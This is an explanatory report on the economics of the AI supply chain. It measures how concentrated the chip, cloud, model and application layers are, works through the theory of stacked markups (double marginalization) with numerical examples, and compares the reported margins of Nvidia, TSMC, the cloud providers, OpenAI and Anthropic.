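# Vertical structure in the AI supply chain: effects on prices, access and safety investment

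## The layers of the AI supply chain and who controls them

The AI supply chain is the group of firms that turn machines, electricity and data into the AI services people use. Economists divide it into layers, which are stages of production with their own buyers and sellers. The four main layers are chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models on which other firms build products) and applications. Layers closer to the raw inputs are called upstream, and those closer to the user are called downstream. Some layers have only a few large sellers, and a few firms work in all four layers, Google most completely.

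### One request, followed upstream

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to find the bug in a file, the assistant sends the question and the relevant code to a foundation model. The assistant is an application, and the model usually belongs to another company. The application's maker reaches the model through a metered interface called an API and pays the model's developer for every token that goes in or comes out. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The model runs in a data center, which the developer often rents from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it is done on accelerators, chips that Nvidia or one of its rivals designed for the arithmetic of AI. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures and packages the chips, ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the circuits,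 and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The programmer's subscription has to cover a payment at every stage.

### What each layer sells, and who sells it

Application makers mostly charge a subscription, sometimes with an extra fee for heavy use. The layer is too varied for a single set of market shares, but coding tools are one example. Anthropic's Claude Code, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the independent Cursor had roughly equal shares of the coding market in early 2026 and together held over 70% of it, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

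Model developers sell inference to other firms by the token and to users of their own chatbots by subscription. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that the number offering the best available quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. But most business spending goes to three developers, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The estimate, cited by Brookings, gives Anthropic 40% of business customers' spending at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, put some competitive pressure on all three.

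Cloud companies rent out computing power, by the hour or under contracts that reserve capacity for years. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives the latest shares from Synergy Research Group, a market-tracking firm: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Alibaba and Oracle 4% each, in a market worth $168 billion for the quarter. Those figures cover cloud infrastructure of every kind, and AI hardware sits in fewer hands. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Owning is not selling, though. Much of this capacity serves its owners' own products and never reaches the rental market.)

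Chip designers sell accelerators by the unit. A top Nvidia chip costs about $30,000, according to Huxiu's Chinese business report *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026). Nvidia's data-center business had $107.6 billion in sales in its latest quarter, according to Tunguz's *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026). Of that, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and platform companies, which are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's.

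Nvidia's share of the market depends on what is counted. Huxiu puts its share of accelerators at about 90%, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The figures differ probably because the lower one includes chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, while the higher one counts only chips sold on the market. That distinction is becoming less clear because Google now sells its accelerators, known as TPUs, to other companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google’s TPU Moment*, reports that in one week of October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with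 twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. AMD has been gaining too. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes smaller rivals winning customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November.

### How concentrated each layer is

The usual yardstick for concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, take each seller's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

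HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500 to the index, while five firms with a tenth each add 500 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

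Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole chain on this one scale, as of July 2026. The last column below comes from dividing his figures.

| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
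| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The cloud row can be checked against Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which gives the three leaders shares of 29%, 20% and 13%. The squares of these shares add up to 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410. This is a lower bound because Akimitsu leaves out small firms whose shares his sources report only as a combined total. The same sum for the third quarter of 2026 is 1,293, so the cloud layer has become a little less concentrated in a year, mostly because Amazon lost market share.

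For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the market leader's share, which is 86% for Nvidia. That share alone contributes about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Even if Nvidia's true share were 60%, the index would be at least 3,600, twice the agencies' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest downstream and steep upstream. This is hard to dispute for the suppliers behind the chip, but his figure for models is less reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to the models they choose, where Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity in July 2026. Counting by use gives cheap models a lot of weight, and the data leave out customers who buy directly from companies such as OpenAI. Menlo's spending shares give a much higher figure of 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, before counting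 other companies. Measured by spending, the model layer is therefore well over the threshold and more concentrated than the cloud layer beneath it. Both sources are incomplete, and they are half a year apart, but spending seems the better weight for questions about prices, since a markup on a model that few people pay for does little harm.

Concentration far upstream also has different effects from concentration close to the user. Akimitsu points out that when an input's price rises by one percent, the cost of the finished product rises by one percent times that input's share of the cost. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely change it. The danger is losing the supply altogether. Accelerators are a large part of the cost of running a model, so a rise in their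 price does raise costs further down the chain.

### How the layers connect

The simplest link between two layers is an arm's-length sale, in which the buyer pays the going price and either side can walk away. A small software firm buying tokens through an API is one example.

Long contracts tie AI companies more closely to their suppliers by fixing terms for years, and equity stakes do so by giving the supplier a share in its customer's success. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $800 billion for chips and computing power, and Parekh puts the part tied to Google's TPUs at roughly $400 billion. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and competes with it in models. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which committed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud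 services.

Under common ownership, which economists call vertical integration, one firm runs both layers and does not need to set a market price between them. Google designs TPUs, installs them in its own data centers, trains its Gemini models on them and puts Gemini into its own products. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of these chips. Firms can also integrate by merging. The rocket company SpaceX bought the model developer xAI in February 2026, and by the third quarter the combined firm had 3% of the cloud market.

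The table shows where eight large firms stood in the AI supply chain in late 2026. The entries for Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips are less reliable than the rest because they come from The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online guide.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud | Foundation models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Largest seller | Mainly a supplier and financier of cloud firms | Own models, a sideline | Few |
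| Google | TPUs, for itself and for sale | 16% of the market | Gemini | Search, office and coding tools |
| Microsoft | Maia | 19% | Own models, plus access to OpenAI's | GitHub Copilot, office tools |
| Amazon | Trainium, for itself and for sale | 26% | Own models, plus a stake in Anthropic | Shopping and voice assistants |
| Meta | MTIA | Large data centers, mainly for its own use | Own models | Assistants in its social networks |
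| OpenAI | Developing one with Broadcom | About 1% | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
| Anthropic | Exploring its own | 2% | Claude | Claude Code, Claude Cowork |
| Alibaba | Own designs | 4% | Qwen | Shopping and office assistants |

Companies with an entry in the same column can differ greatly in scale and in how much they still buy from others. Amazon's cloud business is thirteen times the size of Anthropic's, according to Synergy, and OpenAI has its own chip but still has to buy chips from other companies.

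A table of this sort also doesn't show who deals with whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the industry as a network of organizations linked by their dealings. They started from 36 model developers, collected over 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract every relationship the documents described. After cleaning, 4,520 organizations and about 37,000 links remained. In this network, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links, and TSMC ranks furthest upstream.

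The network shows two patterns that a list of layers misses. First, some pairs of firms have several lasting ties. Microsoft and OpenAI are linked as investor and investee in all 48 months of the data, and as supplier and customer in 39 of them. Second, some money moves in loops, where "upstream" and "downstream" lose some of their meaning. Microsoft invested in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi; G42 helped found the investment firm MGX; MGX invested in OpenAI; and OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft.

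Cen and colleagues also compute an HHI, but they base it on documented relationships rather than sales. It is 540 for computing hardware and 360 for models on the scale used above, so hardware is more concentrated by this measure. These numbers are not comparable with Akimitsu's, because a press release about a pilot project counts as much as a contract worth billions. The researchers acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

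### From few sellers to market power

A market with few sellers does not always have high prices. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that in September 2023 OpenAI had a clear technical lead and most of the market. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had surpassed its original GPT-4, the top models were close substitutes, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running them. Korinek and Vipra still expect the market to tend towards few sellers, because training a model has a large fixed cost that does not depend on how many customers use it. Four terms help to distinguish these ideas.

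Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a model developer, it is mainly the cost of the chip time and electricity needed to answer one more request. It excludes training costs because that money is spent whether or not the request arrives. The markup is the price minus the marginal cost. A seller with no markup never earns back its training costs, so some markup is normal in this industry and not a sign of abuse.

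Price elasticity is the percentage fall in the quantity customers buy when the price rises by one percent. Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above marginal cost without losing so many customers that the higher price becomes unprofitable. Good substitutes raise the elasticity a seller faces and reduce its market power.

Suppose buyers of an AI service take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, and each unit costs the whole chain 20 dollars to supply. If identical sellers undercut one another until the price reaches 20 dollars, buyers take 80 units and no seller has a markup. If one firm controls the whole chain, its most profitable price is 60 dollars. It then sells 40 units at a markup of 40 dollars each and earns 1,600 dollars, compared with 1,599 at a price of 59 or 61. Raising the price by 1% from 60 dollars, or 60 cents, reduces sales by 0.6 units, or 1.5%, so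 the elasticity at that point is 1.5. The markup is two-thirds of the price, which equals 1 divided by the elasticity. This relationship holds for any single seller choosing its most profitable price, so the less its customers respond to price, the larger the markup is as a share of the price.

Several layers of the AI supply chain may have market power at once, and some neighboring layers have the same owner. This structure may affect the price the programmer pays. It may also affect who gets chips, cloud capacity and models, and on what terms, when the supplier is also a competitor. Finally, it may affect how much each firm spends, or how long it delays a product, to make its AI safer when much of the benefit goes to other firms in the chain or to people who never bought anything from it.

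## How markups add up when several layers have market power

When a firm with market power sells to another firm with market power, each adds its own markup, and users pay more than they would if one company owned both firms. Economists call this double marginalization. The two firms also earn less together than a single owner would.

### Two sellers in a row

In the earlier example, demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 dollars, and a single owner earns 1,600 dollars by selling 40 units at 60 dollars each. Customers gain too. The keenest would have paid almost 100 dollars and the least keen just 60, so on average they pay 20 dollars less than the service is worth to them. Their total gain over 40 units, called the consumer surplus, is 800 dollars.

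Now the chain has two firms, a model developer and an application maker, and each is the only seller in its layer. The developer bears the cost of 20 dollars per unit. The application maker buys from the developer at a wholesale price w and has no other costs. The developer sets w first, and the application maker then decides how much to buy and resell. The developer has to predict that decision, so the calculation starts with the application maker.

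The application maker's profit is (100 − Q − w) × Q. An extra unit brings in 100 − 2Q dollars, which is the price of that unit minus the price cut on all the others. The application maker keeps expanding until this amount has fallen to w, so it buys

Q = (100 − w)/2.

The developer therefore earns (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2. This profit is zero at a wholesale price of 20 dollars, where there is no markup, and at 100 dollars, where there are no sales. It peaks halfway between, at 60 dollars. At that price, the application maker buys 20 units and sells them for 80 dollars each. The developer earns 40 × 20 = 800 dollars and the application maker earns 20 × 20 = 400 dollars. Their total of 1,200 dollars is a quarter less than the single owner's profit, and consumer surplus falls from 800 dollars to 200 dollars.

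Each firm is setting the price that maximizes its own profit. If the application maker cut its price from 80 to 79 dollars, it would sell 21 units and earn 19 × 21 = 399 dollars, one dollar less than before. The developer would sell one more unit and earn another 40 dollars. The cut would raise their combined profit by 39 dollars, but the application maker won't make it because its own profit would fall. A single owner would collect both markups, so it would cut the price to 60 dollars.

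### From copper and zinc to antitrust

The French mathematician Cournot described the idea before it had a name, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). He imagined that one monopolist owned all the copper, another owned all the zinc, and the only use for either metal was to make brass. He proved that brass would cost more under two owners than under one. An association of monopolists, he wrote, "will also work for the interest of consumers", the opposite of what happens when makers of the same product join forces.

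Copper and zinc are complements, goods that buyers use together, rather than upstream and downstream products, and a markup on either one reduces sales of both. The same is true of accelerators and ordinary processors in a server that needs both. European Commission merger guidelines, quoted in Salinger's (2008) *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, discuss independent pricing by sellers of complements.

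Cournot's two monopolists set their prices at the same time. In the running example, each would then choose a markup equal to the number of units sold, Q, so the price would be 20 + 2Q. Setting this equal to 100 − Q gives 26⅔ units at 73.33 dollars. The total markup is 53.33 dollars, a third more than the single owner's 40. Charles Ellet, an American engineer, found the same one-third increase in 1839 for tolls on a canal route divided between two companies, according to Linnemer's history of the idea, *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022). The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth objected in 1897 that one seller would move first and anticipate the other's response, which is the assumption that gives the price of 80 dollars.

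Most economists now cite Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950) for the idea of double marginalization, though that phrase first appeared in print in the early 1980s. Linnemer points out that Spengler gave a numerical example but no formal proof, and did not mention Cournot. A court had found the grocery chain A&P guilty of using its vertical integration to sell some goods below cost, and Spengler added the legal conclusion that vertical integration should not be treated as illegal in itself.

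### Three and four monopolists

With more layers, the same step repeats. The application maker buys until w = 100 − 2Q, so the developer faces a demand curve twice as steep as the final one. If the developer has to buy computing power from another monopolist, it buys until the price of that input equals 100 − 4Q. Each monopolist doubles the slope, and the one at the top of the chain expands until it reaches the true cost of 20 dollars. With n monopolists in a row,

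100 − 2ⁿQ = 20, so Q = 80/2ⁿ and P = 100 − 80/2ⁿ.

| Monopolists in a row | Price | Units sold | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 700 | 50 |
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 375 | 12.50 |

If a different monopolist controlled each of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, users would pay 95 dollars for a service that costs 20 dollars to provide. Each added layer raises the price by less than the one before, because the price is approaching the 100 dollars at which nobody buys. The harm is clearer in the quantity sold, which halves with each added layer.

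In the four-layer chain, the chip maker sells at 60 dollars, the cloud company at 80, the model developer at 90 and the application maker at 95. They earn 200, 100, 50 and 25 dollars, so each firm earns twice as much as the next one downstream. *Market Equilibrium in Multi-tier Supply Chain Networks* (Jiang, Lin and Nguyen, 2020) proves a more general version of this result. In a broad class of networks with straight-line demand, a firm earns at least twice as much as any firm downstream whose supply it controls.

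These profits also have to cover fixed costs. A model developer that earns 50 dollars cannot pay a training bill of 60 dollars, even though a single owner of the chain would earn 1,600 dollars. Stacked markups can therefore drive out a firm whose product is well worth making.

### Competition inside a layer

Most layers of the AI supply chain have more than one seller. The standard way to model rival sellers also comes from Cournot, who described two owners of identical mineral springs. In this model, now called Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total.

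Suppose a layer has m equal firms, its customers will pay a − bQ dollars per unit, and its input costs c. A firm that already sells q units and adds one more receives the price of that unit but lowers the price of its other units by b dollars each. It stops expanding when a − bQ − bq = c. Each firm has an equal share, so q = Q/m, and the condition becomes

a − b × (1 + 1/m) × Q = c.

A monopolist doubles the slope of the demand curve that its supplier faces. A layer of m firms multiplies it by only (m + 1)/m, which is 1.5 for two firms and 1.1 for ten. Working up the whole chain gives

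Q = 80 × m₁/(m₁ + 1) × m₂/(m₂ + 1) × … × mₙ/(mₙ + 1).

*Competition and Structure in Serial Supply Chains with Deterministic Demand* derives expressions of this kind for chains with any number of firms at each stage and works out how many firms will enter.

A layer with very many firms has a factor close to one and adds practically no markup. A chain with one monopolist and nine competitive layers therefore has a price of 60 dollars, the same as a chain with only the monopolist. Adding layers raises the price only if those layers are concentrated. Their position in the chain doesn't matter, because the factors give the same product in any order. Jiang and colleagues prove that swapping two neighboring parts of a chain leaves the quantity and total welfare unchanged.

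A rough imitation of the AI industry might have one chip designer, seven equal cloud companies, three model developers and a crowd of application makers. Then

Q = 80 × 1/2 × 7/8 × 3/4 × 1 = 26.25,

and the price is 73.75 dollars. Doubling the number of cloud companies to fourteen would lower the price to 72. Doubling the number of chip designers to two would lower it to 65. A regulator that could add sellers to only one layer should choose the most concentrated one.

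More competition in one layer also benefits every firm with market power in the layers around it. In the running example, a model developer that sells to one application maker charges 60 dollars per unit and earns 800 dollars. With two competing application makers, it charges the same price but sells 26⅔ units and earns 1,067 dollars, while the application makers earn only 178 dollars each.

Sellers in a layer can have less market power than their small number suggests, however. Even two firms with identical products can drive the markup to zero by undercutting each other's prices, which is known as Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the thin markups of model developers in late 2024 were close to this, and noted some signs that developers were selling inference below cost. Selling at a loss in one layer lowers the price users pay. But a firm can undercut its rivals only if it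 has the capacity to serve the customers it wins. Sellers of chips and cloud computing commit to capacity well in advance, so Cournot's model probably fits those layers better.

### When demand has a constant elasticity

On a straight demand line, customers become more sensitive to price as the price rises, which limits how far markups can accumulate. The price elasticity is 1.5 at a price of 60 dollars and 4 at 80 dollars. Economists often use a different curve on which the elasticity, written ε, is the same at every price.

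The rule that a single seller's markup is 1/ε of its price, or (P − c)/P = 1/ε, then gives

P = c × ε/(ε − 1).

An application maker facing this kind of demand multiplies whatever it pays by ε/(ε − 1). When the model developer raises the wholesale price by 1%, the final price also rises by 1% and sales fall by ε percent. The developer therefore faces the same elasticity as the application maker and multiplies its own cost by the same number. With n monopolists in a row,

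P = c × (ε/(ε − 1))ⁿ.

The table gives the final price when the cost is 20 dollars.

| Elasticity | Each layer multiplies by | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 30 | 45 | 67.50 | 101.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 1,620 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 220 | 2,420 | 26,620 | 292,820 |

As the elasticity approaches one, the price grows without limit. At an elasticity of one or less, no price maximizes a monopolist's profit, because every increase reduces its costs without lowering its revenue. A small error in an estimated elasticity near one, such as an estimate for tokens, can therefore change the predicted price greatly.

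Nobody would pay 292,820 dollars for the service, because budgets are limited and customers who barely notice a small price increase will notice a huge one. Fabinger and Weyl (2016), in *Functional Forms for Tractable Economic Models*, attribute the popularity of constant elasticity largely to its convenience. If what people will pay for a product follows their incomes, the constant-elasticity curve fits the upper tail of the 2012 American income distribution well but fits the rest badly. The formula is best used for small changes around an observed price, and the lower rows of the table show the unrealistic results it gives for larger ones.

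The shape of the demand curve also determines which firm earns more. With linear demand, the upstream developer's markup is 40 dollars and the downstream application maker's is 20. With a constant elasticity of 2, the developer buys at 20 dollars and sells at 40, and the application maker buys at 40 and sells at 80, so their markups are 20 and 40 dollars. A high margin at one layer is therefore poor evidence of where market power lies in the chain.

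Competition also lowers markups in this version. Fabinger and Weyl give a general formula, which for constant elasticity implies that a layer of m equal Cournot firms charges its cost times 1/(1 − 1/(mε)). At an elasticity of 1.5, a monopolist charges three times its cost, while two competing firms charge 1.5 times theirs. Adding one rival to one layer of a two-monopolist chain would cut the price from $180 to $90.

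### Prices per unit

All these results assume that each seller charges a fixed price per unit, as much of the AI market does. Model providers charge per token, and they typically bill for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) by the amount of data, as Qian, Mehra and Liu explain in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026).

But the two monopolists in the running example give up 400 dollars in combined profit by each adding a markup, so they have a strong reason to find a better contract. If the developer sold at its cost of 20 dollars, the application maker would choose the single owner's price of 60 and earn 1,600, and the developer could collect its share as a fixed access fee. A two-part tariff like this can remove the second markup, and so can a merger. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that customers use up tokens on purchase and cannot resell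 them. Tokens therefore suit two-part tariffs, because a customer with a low usage fee can't undercut the developer by supplying everyone else.

### Switching to cheaper inputs

In the running example, every unit of the final service uses exactly one unit of the model, whatever the model costs, but real buyers can use less of an expensive input. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulated conversations between shops and their customers using eight models. A conversation that ended in a purchase cost 20 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, less than 5 cents with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and about a third of a cent with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model. GPT-5.4's listed prices were 3.3 times those of the mini version, but it also used more tokens, so each conversation cost 4.4 times as much. How much of this saving a buyer can keep depends on how well the smaller model does the job.

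Buyers can also stay with one model and have it reason less. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets both the price per token and a default amount of reasoning. More reasoning improves accuracy but costs more and takes longer. Each user can accept the default, choose another amount or leave. These options limit what the provider can earn from a higher price, but it still has some leeway in setting the default, because users will accept any default within a certain range.

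Suppose the application maker could replace each unit from the developer with a workaround that costs 35 dollars, perhaps a smaller model with more checking. The developer's best price then falls from 60 dollars to just under 35, so the application maker keeps buying from the developer and never uses the workaround. Because it pays the developer less, the application maker sells 32.5 units at 67.50 dollars instead of 20 units at 80.

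The developer might keep its price at 60 dollars anyway, for instance because its other customers have no workaround. The application maker then switches, and users still pay 67.50 dollars. But each unit now uses 35 dollars of resources instead of 20, so 487.50 dollars that could have been the developer's profit is wasted.

Merging the two firms would end this waste, but mergers can raise prices when buyers have substitutes. Linnemer traces this result to a 1971 paper by Vernon and Graham, in which a monopolist supplies a competitive industry that can vary its mix of inputs. In the running example, many competing application makers that could use the workaround would charge about 35 dollars. If the developer bought all of them and nobody new could enter, it would charge 60 dollars.

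Buyers can switch suppliers more easily for some products than for others. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes routing software that lets a firm send requests to different models without rebuilding its product, which makes multihoming (buying from several suppliers) easier. It also argues that many business customers still depend on a single provider because they have built their product around one model's features or fine-tuned a model on that provider's system. Those customers are closer to the running example, which assumes fixed proportions.

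### Who sets prices first

The 80-dollar price assumes the upstream firm commits to its price and the downstream firm responds. If all sellers set their markups at the same time, the quantity with n monopolists is 80/(n + 1), so four of them sell 16 units at 84 dollars instead of the 5 units at 95 dollars they sell when they move in sequence. An upstream firm that moves first charges more because it knows the firms below will offset part of any increase by cutting their own markups.

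Linnemer shows that this ranking reverses when demand is curved enough, as it is with constant elasticity. Downstream firms then respond to a higher input price by widening their markups, which makes the first mover more cautious. At an elasticity of 3 and a cost of 20 dollars, two monopolists charge 45 dollars in total if they set prices one after the other and 60 if they set them simultaneously. The order of moves affects the size of the harm, but in all these cases the separate firms charge more than a single owner would.

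The running example also assumes that the downstream firm takes its supplier's price as given. That is doubtful for the largest cloud and platform companies, which account for more than half of Nvidia's data-center sales. A large buyer can push its supplier's price down by buying less. *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (Bizzarri, 2026) finds that this raises the price users pay. In the model, every firm can influence both the prices it pays and the prices it charges. A buyer that holds back purchases also has less to sell, so the final price is higher than in the usual models. Profits are also more even, and in a chain of identical layers every firm earns the same.

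This result depends on buyers using their market power by buying less. Bizzarri notes that models in which the two sides bargain directly tend to produce efficient deals, within the limits of what the contract can cover. A cloud company that negotiates the number of chips along with their price may therefore benefit its own customers.

### Pricing beyond today's profit

In the running example, each firm sells a fixed product, has no limit on output, and sets one price to maximize its current profit. A developer trying to win customers before its rivals do may instead accept a low or negative markup now and plan to raise it later. Until then, the combined markup is smaller than the firms' market power would suggest.

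Markups also pay for quality. In the model of Qian and colleagues, one provider supplies two competing application makers, which choose how much to fine-tune. Stronger price competition between them lowers prices but also reduces what they gain from a better product, so they fine-tune less. Users benefit only when computing or data preparation is expensive. The running example holds quality fixed, so it would count every price cut as a gain.

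Shortages change the result more sharply. Suppose there are only enough chips for 15 units of the service. A single owner would sell all 15, at 85 dollars each. So would two successive monopolists, who would have sold 20 if they could. Merging them would not lower the price, because the shortage sets it and ownership only affects who receives the 65 dollars above cost. Cournot noticed that with a limit like this, his theory no longer determined how the sellers would divide the price, and he dismissed the case as a product of abstract assumptions. The case matters in practice for AI, because demand for top accelerators still exceeds supply. High margins at several layers can result from scarce chips as well as from stacked monopolies, and merging the layers would make the service cheaper only in the second case.

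## Measured margins and prices from chips to applications

Companies do not report their markups. The closest figure most of them publish is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supply. In the running example with four monopolists in a row, the chip maker spends 20 dollars per unit and charges 60, so its gross margin is 67%. The cloud company's is 25%, the model developer's 11% and the application maker's 5%. If demand had a constant elasticity, all four margins would be the same. Real margins fit neither pattern well, partly because companies also have to pay for research and training out of their gross margins.

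### Margins by layer

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026. Its gross margin was 74.8%, which means it charged about four times what its products cost to make. The company expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing.

| Company | Layer | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
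|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | Q3 2025 | 59.5% | 51% |
| Nvidia | Chip design | August–October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | Q3 2025 | Not reported | 35% |
| Google Cloud | Cloud | Q3 2025 | Not reported | 24% |
| CoreWeave | Specialist AI cloud | Q3 2025 | Not comparable | 4% |
| OpenAI | Models and applications | 2025 | Not published | −160% |
| Anthropic | Models and applications | Q3 2026 | At least 42%, before non-computing costs | −3% |

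The figures for TSMC and the cloud companies come from their own results and are a year older than Nvidia's. Operating margin also deducts research, sales and administration, so the gross margins of the two big cloud businesses must be higher than the figures in the last column. CoreWeave's business is almost entirely renting out Nvidia chips. Its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and stock pay was 61% of revenue, but its operating profit was only 4%, mostly because its chips lose value as they age.

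OpenAI's figure comes from leaked accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, and reports that about 81% of the direct costs went to Microsoft. Most of what OpenAI spends on serving customers is therefore revenue for the cloud layer.

The listing documents that Anthropic filed in October and amended in November allow a rough range for its margin. Sacra's *Anthropic* uses them to report third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and computing costs of $9.86 billion, which leaves 42% of revenue. But those costs include training and research, and Downing read the October filing as showing that most of Anthropic's computing power goes to research and development. If research and development also made up more than half of the third-quarter computing costs, the computing used to serve customers cost less than 29% of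 revenue, which leaves a margin above 71%.

Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks low, because revenue that quarter was 2.08 times all computing costs, which leaves 52% of revenue even if all computing is counted as a cost of serving customers. Other direct costs, such as payments to cloud marketplaces, could explain the gap. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company does not disclose what it pays them. Anthropic also does not report how many tokens it sells or what each one costs, so outsiders can't calculate a markup per token.

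The application layer is the hardest to measure because application makers such as Cursor rarely publish accounts. They can cut their largest cost, the models they use, by switching to different ones. Sacra notes that Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### Following a subscription dollar

A layer with a gross margin of g spends 1 − g of every dollar it receives on direct costs. If all of that money went to the layer above, multiplying these cost shares would give the share of a user's dollar that reaches the top of the chain. In the example with four monopolists, 18/19 × 8/9 × 3/4 × 1/3 is about 21%, which equals the true cost of 20 dollars divided by the final price of 95 dollars.

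The next table does the same with rounder and more realistic numbers. It uses Nvidia's reported margin and a developer margin within the range for Anthropic. The other two margins are assumptions.

| Layer | Receives | Gross margin | Keeps | Passes upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 100 cents | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Foundation model | 70 | 60% | 42 | 28 |
| Cloud | 28 | 50% | 14 | 14 |
| Chips | 14 | 75% | 10.5 | 3.5 |

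Nvidia has the highest margin, at 75%, but keeps 10.5 cents of the dollar because only 14 cents reaches it. The other 3.5 cents pays for making the chips. Nvidia's actual share is probably smaller, because cloud companies also pay for electricity and buildings.

Nvidia's margin could still matter a lot to users, depending on how the three firms downstream set their prices. If Nvidia halved its price, the cloud company would pay 7 cents for chips instead of 14. If each downstream firm kept its markup the same in cents, the $1 subscription would fall to 93 cents. If each kept the same percentage margin, every price would halve and the subscription would cost 50 cents. If the three were monopolists facing linear demand, each would pass on half of the saving it received, and the user would save less than one cent. A regulator therefore can't work out from margins alone how much cheaper chips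 would help users.

### Paying for training

A gross margin overstates market power when the firm has large fixed costs. Suppose training the model in the running example costs 1,200 dollars. The developer never recovers that cost at a price of 20 dollars. A single owner must charge at least 40 dollars to break even. At that price, it sells 60 units at a markup of 20 dollars each, so its gross margin is 50% but its profit is zero.

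This matters much less for Nvidia, whose operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8% of revenue. After these expenses it still kept 67 cents of every dollar of revenue, so its margin must come mainly from market power, scarcity or both.

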